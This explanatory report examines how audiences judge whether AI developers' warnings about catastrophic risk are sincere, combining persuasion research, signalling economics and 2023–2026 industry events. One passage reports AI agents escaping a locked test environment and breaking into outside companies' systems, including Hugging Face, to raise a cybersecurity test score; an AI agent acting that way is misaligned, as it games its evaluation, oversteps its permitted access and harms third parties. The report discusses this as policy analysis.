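# How audiences judge the sincerity of AI developers' warnings about catastrophic risk

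## What AI developers say about catastrophic risk, and what it means to say it sincerely

A frontier developer is a company that trains some of the most capable general-purpose AI models of its time. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Elon Musk's xAI are the best known. Several of them tell the public that such models could escape human control, or cause mass harm or human extinction. A catastrophic-risk message is a public statement of this kind by a developer, its leaders or its staff.

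Audiences have trouble judging these warnings because the people best placed to see the danger also make their living from the technology that creates it. Some listeners think the developers are sincerely alarmed. Others think they are advertising a frighteningly powerful product or seeking regulatory capture, in which firms shape the rules that govern them to their own advantage, for example to shut out competitors.

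The fear that an AI of human or greater ability might get out of control is older than the business. According to Axios' *OpenAI forced to give safety reassurances as top leaders exit* (2024), this fear helped motivate OpenAI's founding in 2015, and the founders chose a non-profit structure because they thought it the most trustworthy for such work.

### Where the warnings appear, and who reads them

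Chief executives' essays have the widest readership. In January 2026 Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, published a 38-page essay, "The Adolescence of Technology". "Humanity is about to be handed almost unimaginable power," he wrote, as quoted in Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026). Executives make much the same case in testimony to legislators and diplomats. Amodei testified to the US Senate in July 2023, and Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, reportedly spoke about human control of AI at the UN Security Council in September 2026 (The Free Press Journal, *ChatGPT Turns 4*, 2026). Some essays are also written for lawmakers. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, plainly intended in part for the lawmakers he wanted to act faster, Amodei likened political institutions to Treebeard, the Tolkien character who needs a whole day to say hello.

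Staff statements are more personal and often blunter. Jacob Coxon, an Anthropic researcher, resigned in September 2026 with the warning that frontier developers are "gambling with our lives", quoted in Semafor's *How do you price the end of the world?* (2026). Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic (the study of how to make AI systems pursue what their makers intend), kept his job but said Coxon was correct. He put the chance that AI kills all humans within the decade at above 10%, according to the website The State of AI, and added that the company had no plan yet for aligning a superintelligence, an AI far more capable than people.

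An open letter is signed by many people and usually aimed at a government. In July 2026, more than 1,200 employees of rival companies signed "Pacing the Frontier", which asked the US government to support work on ways to slow AI development. Everyone who signs a letter has to accept its wording, so it tends to be short and general.

Developers' technical documents on catastrophic risk are safety frameworks and system cards. A safety framework is a developer's published policy on which dangerous capabilities it tests for and what it will do if it finds them. Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan* reports that Anthropic's framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, requires additional safeguards as models reach specified thresholds of capability and risk. A system card, or model card, is the report a developer publishes with a model, covering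 its tests, risks and safeguards. Outside researchers, regulators and business customers read both kinds of document, partly to look for omissions, meaning information that matters to the reader and that such a document could have given but didn't.

Submissions to governments, such as replies to official consultations and comments on draft bills, address the officials who will write the rules.

A company that wants to sell shares to the American public must by law file an S-1, a form that lists whatever might hurt the investment. Anthropic's became public on 26 October 2026. In it, the company warned that advanced AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" and acknowledged that people inside the organisation share the concern (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*). The risk factors fill 93 of 335 pages, compared with 38 of more than 250 in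 SpaceX's filing, according to Mint's *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI*.

The length of the risk section in Anthropic's IPO filing is weak evidence of sincerity by itself. Jay Ritter, a specialist in share offerings at the University of Florida, pointed out in CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks* that companies going public commonly disclose long lists of risks. The signatures on the filing may be better evidence. The State of AI argued that Anthropic had been able to discuss existential risk for five years with little consequence, whereas officers and directors must sign the filing and large banks underwrite the sale.

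Yet the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, who read the document closely, found the company milder there than elsewhere. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, he complained that the prospectus mentions existential risk only briefly and that Anthropic was "downplaying the danger quite a lot" to sound like a normal company. Someone who knew Anthropic only from Hubinger's post would have a rather different idea of what its people fear than someone who knew it only from the prospectus.

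### How the message changed between 2023 and 2026

The best-known catastrophic-risk message is a 22-word sentence that the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit in San Francisco, published in May 2023. It begins "Mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority" and places that risk alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Altman, Amodei and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind signed it, together with many academics. The sentence was easy to sign because it included no mechanism, date or remedy, but those omissions also made it difficult to test.

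In the same month, Altman and his OpenAI colleagues Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever published a post on how to govern superintelligence. They expected such systems to be more powerful than any earlier technology and urged readers "not to water down the focus on them" by applying similar standards to much weaker systems. They also defended building superintelligence despite the risks, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI bosses share some thoughts on how to control a superintelligence*.

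In early 2026, AI developers began to put more emphasis on harms that listeners could imagine happening within a year or two, mainly job losses and cyberattacks. Amodei's January essay was still about civilisation-scale damage, but when he listed the serious risks again that September, he included cyberattacks, bioterrorism and "serious economic disruption" alongside the loss of control over AI systems.

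On 21 July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its AI agents, programs that carry out long tasks by themselves, had escaped a locked testing environment and broken into the systems of at least two outside companies, including Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. They did it to score higher on a cybersecurity test. Altman later said on a podcast that "we may have to pace the rate of AI development" so that society has time to harden itself (Axios, *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*, 2026).

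The open letter "Pacing the Frontier" came out on 28 July, a week after the disclosure. Its signatories urged the US government to back an international effort to build the "technical and governance tools needed to deliberately pace the frontier" of automated AI development (MLex, *Frontier US AI employees call for 'pacing' of development*, 2026). A few days later, Willison (2026) counted 1,324 names, including OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. The signatories wanted the means to slow down if that ever became necessary (Nolan, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, 2026), but did not ask anyone to slow down yet. OpenAI as a company endorsed the letter in similarly guarded terms, saying it expected that the world would need to pace AI "at some point in the future" (Mowshowitz, *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*).

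Amodei dropped the conditional on 12 September. "We must slow the pace at which we improve the capabilities of AI models," wrote Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, and he gave two reasons. AI had begun to speed up the building of its own successors, a process known as recursive self-improvement, which could outrun anyone's ability to understand the results. And the agents in the Hugging Face break-in had shown a kind of misbehaviour that, in a more capable swarm, "could have caused catastrophic damage". He thought that calls for a slowdown in 2023 had made little sense, because the models of that time were too weak to teach researchers much about the danger. He also acknowledged that critics had accused his company of hype and regulatory capture. His plan has three steps:

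1. Each frontier developer gives outside evaluators continuing access like that of an employee, so that they can check whether it keeps its safety commitments. Anthropic committed itself to this step at once.
2. Developers in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress, with government help where the law stands in the way.
3. Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, as far as anyone can verify compliance.

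Pacing, he added, does not mean halting training or technical progress.

Altman replied the same day that he agreed "we need to pace the frontier" and that OpenAI would take in evaluators on the same terms. A day later he wrote that companies need not wait for legislation or for the antitrust exemption Amodei had sought so that competitors could coordinate. Musk wrote, "Dario is right". The Indian Express' *Should frontier AI development slow down?* collected these replies and reported investor David Sacks's doubts about Amodei's motives.

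The agreement was more limited than it looked. Altman had accepted the first step and the general aim. According to Outlook India's *Why AI’s Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started*, Musk had backed no particular policy. He soon said that research was unlikely to slow, though companies could keep new capabilities from the public. Satya Nadella, the head of Microsoft, backed independent auditors but also wanted the benefits of AI to spread faster, and he insisted that a handful of entities must not control the frontier, as The Indian Express reported.

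Governments were even less receptive. Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* reports that President Trump refused and that the Chinese newspaper Global Times described the proposal as an attempt to curb China's AI. Alberto found that commentators ranged from those who saw a marketing ploy before a share sale to those who thought pacing was nowhere near enough.

Both companies went further on 30 November. Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) outlined a federal law with five elements: risk assessment, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, a speed limit to prevent full recursive self-improvement, and pacing of the frontier as a whole. It still called a complete stop "both infeasible and undesirable". Altman and Brockman proposed limits on how intelligent AI may become relative to people, which could loosen over time, and said OpenAI would rather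 never build superintelligence than surrender human control of the future. NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026) reported that OpenAI favours perplexity, a measure of how well a language model predicts text, as the basis for thresholds at which a developer would have to demonstrate its safeguards. Three and a half years earlier, the message had been a single sentence that proposed no remedy.

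Terry (2026), in *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI*, wrote that Amodei's proposals met a "chilly reception" outside Anthropic. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, supported much of the proposed legislation but objected that Amodei mostly asserts, rather than argues, that careful work will make AI turn out well.

### Sincerity, credibility and trust

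A statement is sincere if the speaker believes it. A sincere speaker can still be wrong or make money from the statement, so proving that Anthropic gains from a warning does not prove that Amodei disbelieves it.

Applying the definition requires knowing exactly what the speaker asserted. Hubinger gave a probability, so he is sincere if he really does put the chance above 10%. Human survival would not by itself prove him wrong, since an event with a one in ten chance usually doesn't happen. Amodei has put the probability that AI destroys humanity at between 10% and 25%, as Nolan reported, and in November he wrote of the risks that "with the right choices, we can make them very small". These claims are compatible because the second depends on making the right choices. Somebody who believes both must think there is at least roughly a one in ten chance that the people in charge will choose badly,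 because nearly all of the danger has to come from those cases.

Sincerity is even harder to define for a company, which has no single set of beliefs for its words to match. The executives and lawyers who write a prospectus may disagree about the risk of extinction. It makes more sense to ask which people endorse a statement and what they believe.

Credibility is the extent to which an audience believes a source is both informed and truthful about the matter at hand. Listeners suspect a knowledge bias when they think a speaker's background has distorted the speaker's view. For instance, someone might suppose that years among like-minded colleagues have led a researcher to overestimate the risk of catastrophe. Listeners suspect a reporting bias when they think the speaker knows the truth but has reason not to say it, as an executive might shortly before a share sale.

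Trust is the willingness to rely on a developer to handle the risk well. People can believe a developer's warning and still have little trust in the developer, sometimes because they believe the warning. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) agreed with Amodei that commercial racing makes the risks worse and was willing to assume Amodei's concern was genuine. Karpf concluded that this was a reason to stop entrusting Amodei with so much power.

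### Belief, gain, conduct and truth

People arguing about these warnings often fail to distinguish whether the speakers believe what they say, whether they gain from saying it, whether they act on it, and whether it is true. Each question needs different evidence. For example, private remarks are evidence about belief, and share prices are evidence about gain. For conduct, it is useful to borrow economists' distinction between cheap talk and costly signals. Cheap talk is a statement the speaker can make without giving anything up, whether or not it is true. A costly signal is an act that would require a much greater sacrifice from an insincere actor than from a sincere one.

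One forecast from the September essay shows how the answers can differ. Amodei worried that within six to twelve months a swarm of agents could be capable of "taking over the entire internet with a persistent botnet" (a network of hijacked computers) and causing hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. His company was then preparing to sell shares, and even if he believed every word, a forecast that made AI sound immensely powerful and Anthropic sound careful could well have helped the sale. Anthropic listed on 19 November and raised $81.3 billion, according to UA.News' *A six-week pause and a "cap" on superintelligence* (2026). The company also acted partly in line with the warning by starting to work with embedded evaluators and delaying the training of its next model by at least six weeks.

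None of this affects whether the forecast is correct. The twelve months run out in September 2027. If the best models still cannot sustain such an attack by then, Amodei will have issued a false warning that he believed and benefited from. If he had privately thought the danger remote, and a capable swarm had then appeared on schedule, the warning would have been true but insincere.

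## How people infer a speaker's motive from a warning

Psychologists who study persuasion treat judging sincerity as everyday reasoning about causes. A listener asks why the speaker made a claim. The speaker may have noticed that it is true, may have always held such beliefs, or may be responding to the situation, such as an audience that wants to hear such claims.

The social psychologist Harold Kelley described two rules that listeners seem to follow. Under the discounting principle, they give less weight to one cause when they can see another plausible one, so a dealer's praise of a car tells them little about the car. Under the augmentation principle, they give a cause more weight when it had to overcome resistance, so if the dealer advises against buying, they infer that something is probably wrong with the car.

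Wood (1978), in *Generality of the causal inference mediation of opinion change*, arranged the process in steps:

1. Before the message, the listener uses what they know about the speaker and the situation to predict what the speaker will say.
2. After the message, the listener works out why the speaker took that position. If the prediction came true, the speaker's background or circumstances can explain it. If it failed, the facts of the matter become the likelier explanation.
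3. The listener then decides whether the speaker is biased.
4. That decision affects how far the listener's own opinion moves.

Discounting a speaker's word means treating it as weaker evidence for the claim. It doesn't make the claim less likely than it was before the speaker made it. For example, a car may still be excellent even if the dealer praising it wants to sell it.

### Knowledge bias and reporting bias

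The distinction between a distorted view and a dishonest report comes from an experiment by Alice Eagly, Wendy Wood and Shelly Chaiken (1978), which Wood's thesis describes. Participants read about a small town whose main employer was polluting the river. The company could overhaul its waste disposal and risk financial trouble, or change it gradually and risk ruining the river permanently. A lawyer running for mayor gave a speech favouring the environment.

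The experimenters varied what participants knew about the lawyer. Some learned that he had earlier ties to industry or to environmental interests. Others learned that he was speaking either to company workers or to environmentalists and businesspeople who depended on tourism.

When the lawyer had a pro-environment background, participants thought he was sincere but suspected that his background had biased his view of the facts. When he spoke to environmentalists, participants thought he was insincere, because he might have been telling his audience what they wanted to hear. In both cases he was less persuasive than a lawyer whose speech went against his background or his audience's views.

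A listener who says "they would say that" about an AI developer may suspect either bias. Both are reasons to discount the warning, but only suspecting reporting bias means doubting the developer's sincerity.

Wood tested the mechanism again with 288 female students. Each read two interviews with a student called Jim H., one about freedom of speech and one about restricting pornography on campus. On pornography, Jim always disagreed with the participant. His position followed from his view of free speech in some cases and clashed with it in others. A control group did not know his view of free speech.

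When Jim's position clashed with his known outlook, participants attributed it more to the factual evidence and rated him less biased and more objective. Their ratings of his sincerity did not differ. This fits the theory, since his background gave them reason to doubt his judgement but not his candour.

It is less clear whether any of this changed minds. Wood reports in her results section that participants moved further towards Jim when he took the expected position, but she reports the reverse in her discussion, and the overall effect was only marginal. In the groups that knew Jim's outlook, the inferences about causes explained only 10% to 14% of the variation in how biased he seemed.

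Participants who heard the unexpected position remembered somewhat fewer of Jim's arguments. Wood suggested that once they had decided he was unbiased, they saw less need to study what he said. An earlier experiment by Eagly and Chaiken used topics closer to students' lives, such as their job prospects, and found that students remembered more of the surprising speaker's arguments. Chaiken (1980) generalized this contrast by distinguishing systematic readers, who work through the arguments, from heuristic readers, who rely on easier cues such as the speaker's identity. Suspicions about motive should therefore matter most among people who do not feel that the subject concerns them.

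### Arguing against one's own interest

Elaine Walster, Elliot Aronson and Darcy Abrahams (1966) ran the classic demonstration of the augmentation principle. According to Rozenberg Quarterly's *Being Human Chapter 8 Persuasion*, they found that a criminal could be very persuasive when he argued for stronger law enforcement. People don't usually take advice on justice from criminals, but this one stood to lose from what he recommended, so listeners could not attribute his argument to self-interest.

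Other researchers have obtained similar results with different speakers and topics. Wood listed nine studies published between 1942 and 1976, including the one by Walster's team. In these studies, speakers who took positions that went against their character or situation generally seemed more honest, expert and impartial, and persuaded more people.

But she pointed out that few of these studies had checked what listeners expected to hear, and fewer had asked them why they thought the speaker took that position. Some experiments failed to produce the effect. In one from 1968, a speaker who said what listeners expected lost a little credibility but was just as persuasive as a speaker they knew nothing about. Experiments from several laboratories support the general finding, but there is less evidence for the mental steps behind it.

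To use this cue, listeners must also know which conclusion would serve the speaker's interest. Birnbaum and Stegner (1979) gave participants this knowledge in *Source Credibility in Social Judgment*. In five experiments, participants estimated the value of hypothetical used cars, partly from the opinions of people who had examined them. These advisers differed in mechanical expertise, and each was a friend of the buyer, a friend of the seller, or neutral.

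A friend of the seller has a reason to name a high price, so the buyer can take it seriously if that friend names a low one. But if the buyer doesn't know whose friend the adviser is, the same low price might be a frank admission or a trick to make the seller accept less, and the buyer can't correct for bias in either direction.

### Companies that claim to mean well

A company's reputation affects how people judge what it says. Peters, Covello and McCallum (1997), in *The Determinants of Trust and Credibility in Environmental Risk Communication*, used survey data to show that trust and credibility depended on how knowledgeable, how open and honest, and how caring people thought a source was. Defying a negative stereotype was key to improving trust and credibility, which resembles the lesson of the criminal. However, a survey cannot easily establish whether people trust a company because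 it seems caring or think it caring because they already trust it.

When a company with a reputation for greed tries to counter it by saying that it is acting for the public good, the claim may backfire. Terwel (2009), in *Origins and consequences of public trust*, explained why. People value concern for the environment more highly than concern for profit, but they expect an industrial firm to act for profit. If the firm professes concern for the environment, they may conclude that it is hiding its real motive. Admitting that it hopes to make money is less admirable but sounds more honest.

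Terwel studied carbon capture and storage, which collects carbon dioxide from power plants and other industrial sites and stores it underground. He chose it partly because most people cannot assess the technology themselves and must rely on their trust in the organisations involved, as is also true of advanced AI.

Experimental support for his argument is mixed. Terwel, Harinck and colleagues (2009), in *Just say what they expect you to say*, asked 78 students at Leiden University to read a case for carbon storage that came from either environmental groups or industrial firms and gave either an environmental or an economic argument. The students held the expected stereotypes, rating industry's economic motives at 6.13 on a seven-point scale and its environmental motives at 2.95.

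Environmental groups seemed more honest when they made environmental arguments (4.64) than economic ones (3.75). Industrial firms seemed more honest when they made economic arguments (3.58) than environmental ones (3.03), but the difference was not statistically significant. Both of the firms' scores were below both of the environmental groups' scores. Trust correlated more strongly with perceived honesty (0.76) than with perceived competence (0.34).

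Three experiments that de Vries and colleagues published in 2015 seemed to offer stronger support. Participants read that a fictitious oil company was investing in carbon storage, either "because of the natural environment" or "because of the profit". They then rated how far the company was greenwashing, or overstating its environmental virtue. In all three experiments, participants suspected more greenwashing when the stated motive was environmental. In the second, the average rating was 4.96 for the environmental motive and 3.65 for the profit motive.

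Løhre, Høstaker and Hoprekstad (2024), in *Profit Motives, Environmental Motives, and Perceived Corporate Greenwashing Revisited*, repeated the second experiment with a much larger sample and a preregistered plan, and the effect disappeared. The table gives the effect size as the difference between the two groups' averages in standard deviations. A positive number means that the environmental motive looked more like greenwashing.

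| Experiment | Participants | Effect size | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| de Vries and colleagues, experiment 1 | 57 | 1.26 | 0.55 to 1.95 |
| de Vries and colleagues, experiment 2 | 46 | 0.98 | 0.37 to 1.59 |
| de Vries and colleagues, experiment 3 | 54 | 1.43 | 0.82 to 2.02 |
| Replication by Løhre and colleagues | 516 | −0.09 | −0.38 to 0.21 |

The replication deserves more weight than the originals because small experiments can detect only large effects, and the large effects they report are often flukes. Løhre and colleagues also found that people had warmer attitudes towards a company that stated either an environmental motive or a mix of environmental and profit motives than towards one that spoke only of profit. The result was exploratory, but it goes against the advice that a company should talk only about money.

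Other studies of energy firms also suggest that admitting self-interest can hurt. van Prooijen, Bartels and Meester, in *Communicated and attributed motives for sustainability initiatives in the energy industry*, wrote messages in which an oil company said it was cutting its emissions out of concern for the environment. Some versions added that it expected to benefit financially, some that the law required the cuts, and some gave both reasons. The financial admission made readers less likely to think the company was sincerely concerned and more likely to think it was self-serving. The legal admission also made the company seem less sincerely concerned, but not more self-serving.

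Van Prooijen's *Public trust in energy suppliers' communicated motives for investing in wind power* (2019) found in three experiments that stating concern for the environment made an energy supplier seem more sincere and raised trust in it.

van Prooijen and colleagues had an explanation for the conflict with the carbon storage studies. They drew on work by Mark Forehand and Sonya Grier (2003), in which an admission of self-interest improved people's opinion of a company only if something had first prompted them to think about its motives. Carbon storage is unfamiliar and a little alarming, so people may look for a hidden motive. Wind power is popular, and they don't. The idea is plausible, but the replication by Løhre's team used an oil company and carbon storage, which should have been ideal conditions for suspicion, and the effect still did not appear.

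Yeosun Yoon, Zeynep Gürhan-Canli and Norbert Schwarz (2006) studied good works by companies with bad reputations. According to van Prooijen and colleagues' summary, good works helped a company if people thought its intentions were sincere, but could achieve nothing or even damage its image if its intentions seemed ambiguous or insincere. Looking sincere is therefore hardest for the firms that would gain most from it, because people already distrust them.

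In *Attribution and attributional processes of organizations' environmental messages*, Shin and Ki (2021) found that specific environmental messages led audiences to infer genuine concern, while vague ones led them to infer an ulterior motive. The inferred motive then affected how credible they found both the message and the organisation.

### When frankness looks like a technique

In 1994 the marketing scholars Marian Friestad and Peter Wright proposed the persuasion knowledge model. They argued that people learn over a lifetime what advertisers and salespeople want and which tactics they use, and that listeners combine this knowledge with what they know about the topic and the speaker.

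Listeners can interpret a feature of a message differently once they recognise it as a tactic. A shop assistant who tells a customer that a coat doesn't suit her seems frank, until she overhears him say the same thing to the next customer and then fetch a more expensive coat. The model is more a framework for research than a single prediction that an experiment could refute, but it explains why speaking against one's own interest may stop persuading people once they know it is an effective tactic.

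People trying to persuade others have reason to admit faults. Parmy Olson's Straits Times column *AI's doomsday hype highlights the dark art of marketing* cites research going back to the 1940s in which admitting an argument's weaknesses made it more persuasive, especially to educated or sceptical audiences.

In a 1999 meta-analysis of many earlier experiments, Daniel O'Keefe found that messages that raise an objection and then answer it are more persuasive than one-sided messages. Messages that raise an objection without answering it had no such advantage.

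Lawyers use a related tactic called stealing thunder, in which they reveal bad news about their own client before the other side can. In mock trials that Kipling Williams, Martin Bourgeois and Robert Croyle reported in 1993, jurors were more lenient towards a defendant whose own lawyer had brought up the damaging facts first.

By these standards, Amodei's essays are well constructed to persuade, because they describe a terrible danger and then explain how the right choices could make it very small. People already feared uncontrollable AI before Anthropic existed, so somebody would have raised the fear even if the company hadn't. An honest person who feared a disaster and had a plan to prevent it would write in much the same order, so none of this is evidence that Amodei is insincere. Hubinger's statement that Anthropic had no plan yet for aligning a superintelligence is closer to an unanswered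 objection. O'Keefe's results suggest it should be less persuasive, and for that reason a listener might find it harder to explain as salesmanship.

People sometimes accept a message that they know is meant to persuade them. In Rabinovich, Morton and Birney's *Communicating climate science* (2012), participants who expected scientists to persuade were more receptive to a persuasive message than to an informative one, while those who thought scientists only meant to inform showed the opposite pattern. Messages worked best when they matched the motive participants already attributed to scientists, and trust in scientists mediated this effect. A developer that presents a campaign for legislation as neutral information might therefore do itself more harm than one that campaigns openly.

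### A company that says its product may be lethal

These experiments involved a candidate for mayor, a student, oil companies and climate scientists, so applying their results to AI developers is extrapolation. Even the oil companies are an imperfect match, because they claimed good intentions for projects that were supposed to help the environment, whereas an AI developer warns the public that its own main product might kill people. The findings about how people reason about motives should carry over better than any particular number.

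The warning appears to go against the company's interest, because it invites regulation and may frighten customers. A listener who notices this will reason, as Walster's participants could about the criminal, that a company would hardly say such a thing about its own product unless it believed it.

The warning also serves the company's interest, because a system that could end civilisation must be extraordinarily capable, and investors and customers pay for capability. A listener who thinks of this motive will discount the warning. Olson called fear "the ultimate sales pitch". She recalled that in 2019 OpenAI first withheld its GPT-2 model as too dangerous, then released it, and that the only result was greater curiosity about what the company was building.

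Both listeners are using the self-interest cue correctly. A car dealer who says a car is too fast to be safe has criticised it or praised it, depending on the buyer. With AI, it is also hard to tell whose friend the speaker is, in Birnbaum and Stegner's terms. The same warning could lose the company a cautious customer, win it an ambitious one and persuade a senator to write a law. Even someone with access to the company's accounts would find the net effect on its profits difficult to estimate, so a member of the public cannot draw a clear conclusion from the cue.

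Listeners' prior trust in a company can determine whether they think its warning is sincere. If a sincere company and an insincere one would be equally likely to issue the warning, hearing it shouldn't change how honest anyone thinks the company is. Two listeners who were 80% and 20% confident in the company's honesty should stay at those levels, and each may feel that the warning fits what they already thought.

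Prior trust can also lead the same warning to raise one listener's confidence in a company's sincerity and lower another's, because it affects what they think an insincere company would do. In an invented example, two listeners start at even odds on whether a warning is sincere, and both think a sincerely worried company would issue it 60% of the time. The first has generally found technology companies cautious about alarming their customers, and thinks an insincere company would issue the warning only 20% of the time. This listener should become 75% confident that the company is sincere. The second has watched the industry exaggerate for years and thinks an insincere company would issue the warning 90% of the time, so this listener's confidence should fall to 40%.

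Two people can reason correctly from the same warning and still infer different motives because they disagree about how insincere companies behave. Repeating the warning will not settle that disagreement, but evidence that distinguishes sincere companies from insincere ones, such as a costly signal, could.

The setting of a warning may also affect which motive people infer. The lawyer in Eagly, Wood and Chaiken's study gained credibility when he said something his audience would not want to hear. By that logic, a warning to investors should be more convincing than the same warning to safety researchers. Anthropic's prospectus seems to be such a warning, since few investors want to read about human extinction in a share offer.

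The law requires a company to list its risks, so readers can attribute the warnings in a disclosure to legal duty. If the results on oil companies apply here, knowing about that duty should make the disclosure look less heartfelt but no more self-serving. A voluntary essay like Amodei's could reflect real concern, but a suspicious reader will look for a commercial motive because no legal duty explains it.

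A warning from a departing employee is harder to explain as marketing. When Coxon resigned from Anthropic, he was no longer speaking for a company with something to sell. This weakens the suspicion of reporting bias but does little about knowledge bias, because someone can give up a good job over a mistaken belief picked up from colleagues. Critics who think the AI safety community has frightened itself can therefore accept that departing employees are sincere and still find their warnings unconvincing.

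If Shin and Ki's findings extend to AI, more specific warnings might help persuade people that the speaker is genuinely worried. Amodei's forecast about a swarm of agents should then seem more sincere than the 2023 extinction statement. An insincere speaker also has some reason to avoid specific claims, because they can turn out to be embarrassingly false. But such a speaker might still use detail to make an advertisement more vivid.

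People may remember a warning after they have forgotten their doubts about the speaker's motives. Hovland and Weiss (1951) found that readers at first discounted material from untrustworthy sources, but over time tended to stop connecting it with its source. If people treat AI warnings the same way, someone who dismisses a chief executive's essay as hype could later worry about the danger it described, having forgotten who wrote it and why they dismissed it.

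## When a warning or a silence tells the audience something

Since the 1970s, economists have studied what a listener can learn from a statement, a sacrifice or a silence. In their models, the speaker knows something the listener doesn't, and the listener knows what the speaker stands to gain.

### Talk that costs nothing

*Strategic Information Transmission*, a survey of experiments by Blume, Lai and Lim (2017), describes cheap talk as messages that do not directly affect anyone's payoff. Such messages can still be informative. If a woman phones a friend to say which café she is in, her words alone do not benefit or harm either of them, but the friend has good reason to believe her because they both want to meet.

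According to lecture notes from MIT OpenCourseWare, a speaker who wants the same thing as the listener can reveal everything, and the listener can believe it. At the other extreme, where one side's gain is always the other's loss, the listener can learn nothing from what the speaker says.

The interests of developers and the public partly overlap. Both would lose from a catastrophe, but developers also want sales and favourable laws. Crawford and Sobel analysed such cases in *Strategic Information Transmission* (1982) and found that the speaker will indicate only which of several ranges the truth falls in. Listeners generally learn more when the two sides' interests are closer.

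An invented example shows why. Suppose a developer has privately rated the danger of its next model from 0 to 100, and lawmakers think every rating is equally likely. The developer wants them to act as if the danger were 10 points higher than it is, perhaps because strict rules would hurt its smaller rivals. If lawmakers took its stated rating at face value, the developer would add 10 points. They would learn to subtract 10, so it would add 20, and soon the stated ratings would give lawmakers no information about the danger.

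The developer could still inform lawmakers with two vague words, calling any danger it rates below 30 "modest" and any above 30 "serious". Lawmakers who hear "modest" assume 15, the middle of the lower range, and those who hear "serious" assume 65, the middle of the upper range. A developer whose true rating is 30 wants them to act on 40, which is halfway between 15 and 65, so it has no reason to prefer either word. With a lower rating it does better by saying "modest", and with a higher one by saying "serious". It therefore has no reason to misuse the words, although it would exaggerate an exact figure.

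The developer can sustain at most two such categories with a bias of 10 points, and at most five with a bias of 2 points. With a bias of 25 points or more, nothing it said would be informative.

The 2023 extinction statement was very vague, as this reasoning predicts when speakers' interests differ somewhat from their audience's. But statements with many signatories tend to be vague anyway. A numerical estimate such as Amodei's 10% to 25% isn't necessarily more informative, because nobody can check it against his private beliefs.

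The model also assumes that lawmakers know which way the developer wants to push them, and how far. But some critics think developers exaggerate the danger to impress investors, while others think they play it down to avoid regulation.

People don't always behave as the theory predicts. In laboratory games that Hongbin Cai and Joseph Tao-Yi Wang reported in 2006, speakers were more truthful and listeners more trusting than they would have been if they cared only about their winnings.

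### Sacrifices that an insincere company would avoid

Michael Spence showed in 1973 how an act can be informative when words are not. *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (2018) summarises his argument. An employer offers a high wage to applicants with a certain level of education and a lower wage to the rest. If reaching that level is sufficiently harder for less able people, they will settle for the lower wage, and only the able will get the qualification. The employer can then infer ability from the qualification, even if the applicants learned nothing useful on the course.

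The same condition applies to sincerity. A sacrifice separates sincere companies from insincere ones if the reward for convincing the audience is greater than what a sincere company loses by making the sacrifice but smaller than what an insincere one loses.

Suppose, for example, that a company could earn $100 million by releasing a model. A sincerely worried company thinks there is a one in ten chance that the release would cause a disaster costing it $700 million. It therefore expects to lose $70 million that way, and holding the model back costs it only $30 million on balance. A company that privately thinks the danger imaginary would give up the full $100 million. What each of them does depends on how much it would gain by convincing people that it is sincere:

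| Gain from convincing people | Sincere company | Insincere company | What the audience learns |
|---|---|---|---|
| $20 million | Releases | Releases | Nothing |
| $50 million | Holds back | Releases | Which company is sincere |
| $150 million | Holds back | Holds back | Nothing |

In the last case both companies make a real sacrifice, but the audience still learns nothing from it. If customers and regulators reward visible caution generously enough, companies that don't believe in the danger will also find caution worthwhile. Rosenstock (2023), in *Beneficence Signaling in AI Development Dynamics*, connects this kind of loss of a signal's value with Goodhart's law, the adage that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target.

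The example also works only if a disaster would hurt the worried company or the company would care about the harm to others. If the harm would fall on strangers and the company didn't care about them, it would release the model even though it believed its own warning. It might do the same if it expected a rival to release an equally dangerous model a month later, since holding back would then prevent little harm. A costly signal can therefore be good evidence that a company is sincere, but a sincere company may have reasons not to send one.

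Rosenstock compares costly signals with signals that are hard to fake. Some gazelles leap high into the air when they see a predator, which a slow or sickly gazelle can't easily do. Poisonous frogs warn predators off with bright colours, but some harmless frogs have bright colours too. An essay about catastrophic risk is more like the frog's colouring, because a company that believes none of it could still hire someone to write it.

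Researchers at CSET, a technology policy centre at Georgetown University, use a slightly different definition. For them, a costly signal is a statement or action for which the sender will pay a political, reputational or monetary price if it backs down or fails to keep its word. They distinguish four mechanisms:

- Tying hands means making a commitment in public, such as a promise to test models before release.
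- Sunk costs are built in from the start, as when a company invests heavily in facilities for testing.
- Instalment costs fall due later, as with continuing verification of AI systems.
- Reducible costs come at the beginning, but the sender may recover them over time. An example is investment in models whose workings are easier to interpret.

By this classification, a safety framework ties a developer's hands, and the continuing access that Amodei promised outside evaluators is an instalment cost. Neither necessarily meets Spence's condition. Breaking a public promise harms a developer only if somebody notices the breach and penalises the developer for it, so a developer that expects no penalty can promise as freely as it can warn. Continuing access is harder to fake if the evaluators can see what matters and may publish what they find.

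### How far an audience should change its mind

Bayes' rule shows how much an observation should change a belief. The listener starts with the odds that a company is sincere and multiplies them by the probability that a sincere company would behave as this one did, divided by the probability that an insincere one would.

Suppose a listener thinks a company is as likely to be sincere as not, so the odds are 1 to 1. The listener also thinks a sincere company would issue a warning with probability 0.8 and an insincere one would do so with probability 0.6, because warnings attract investors and attention. If the company issues a warning, the odds that it is sincere rise to 0.8 to 0.6, or 4 to 3, and the listener should be about 57% confident that it is sincere.

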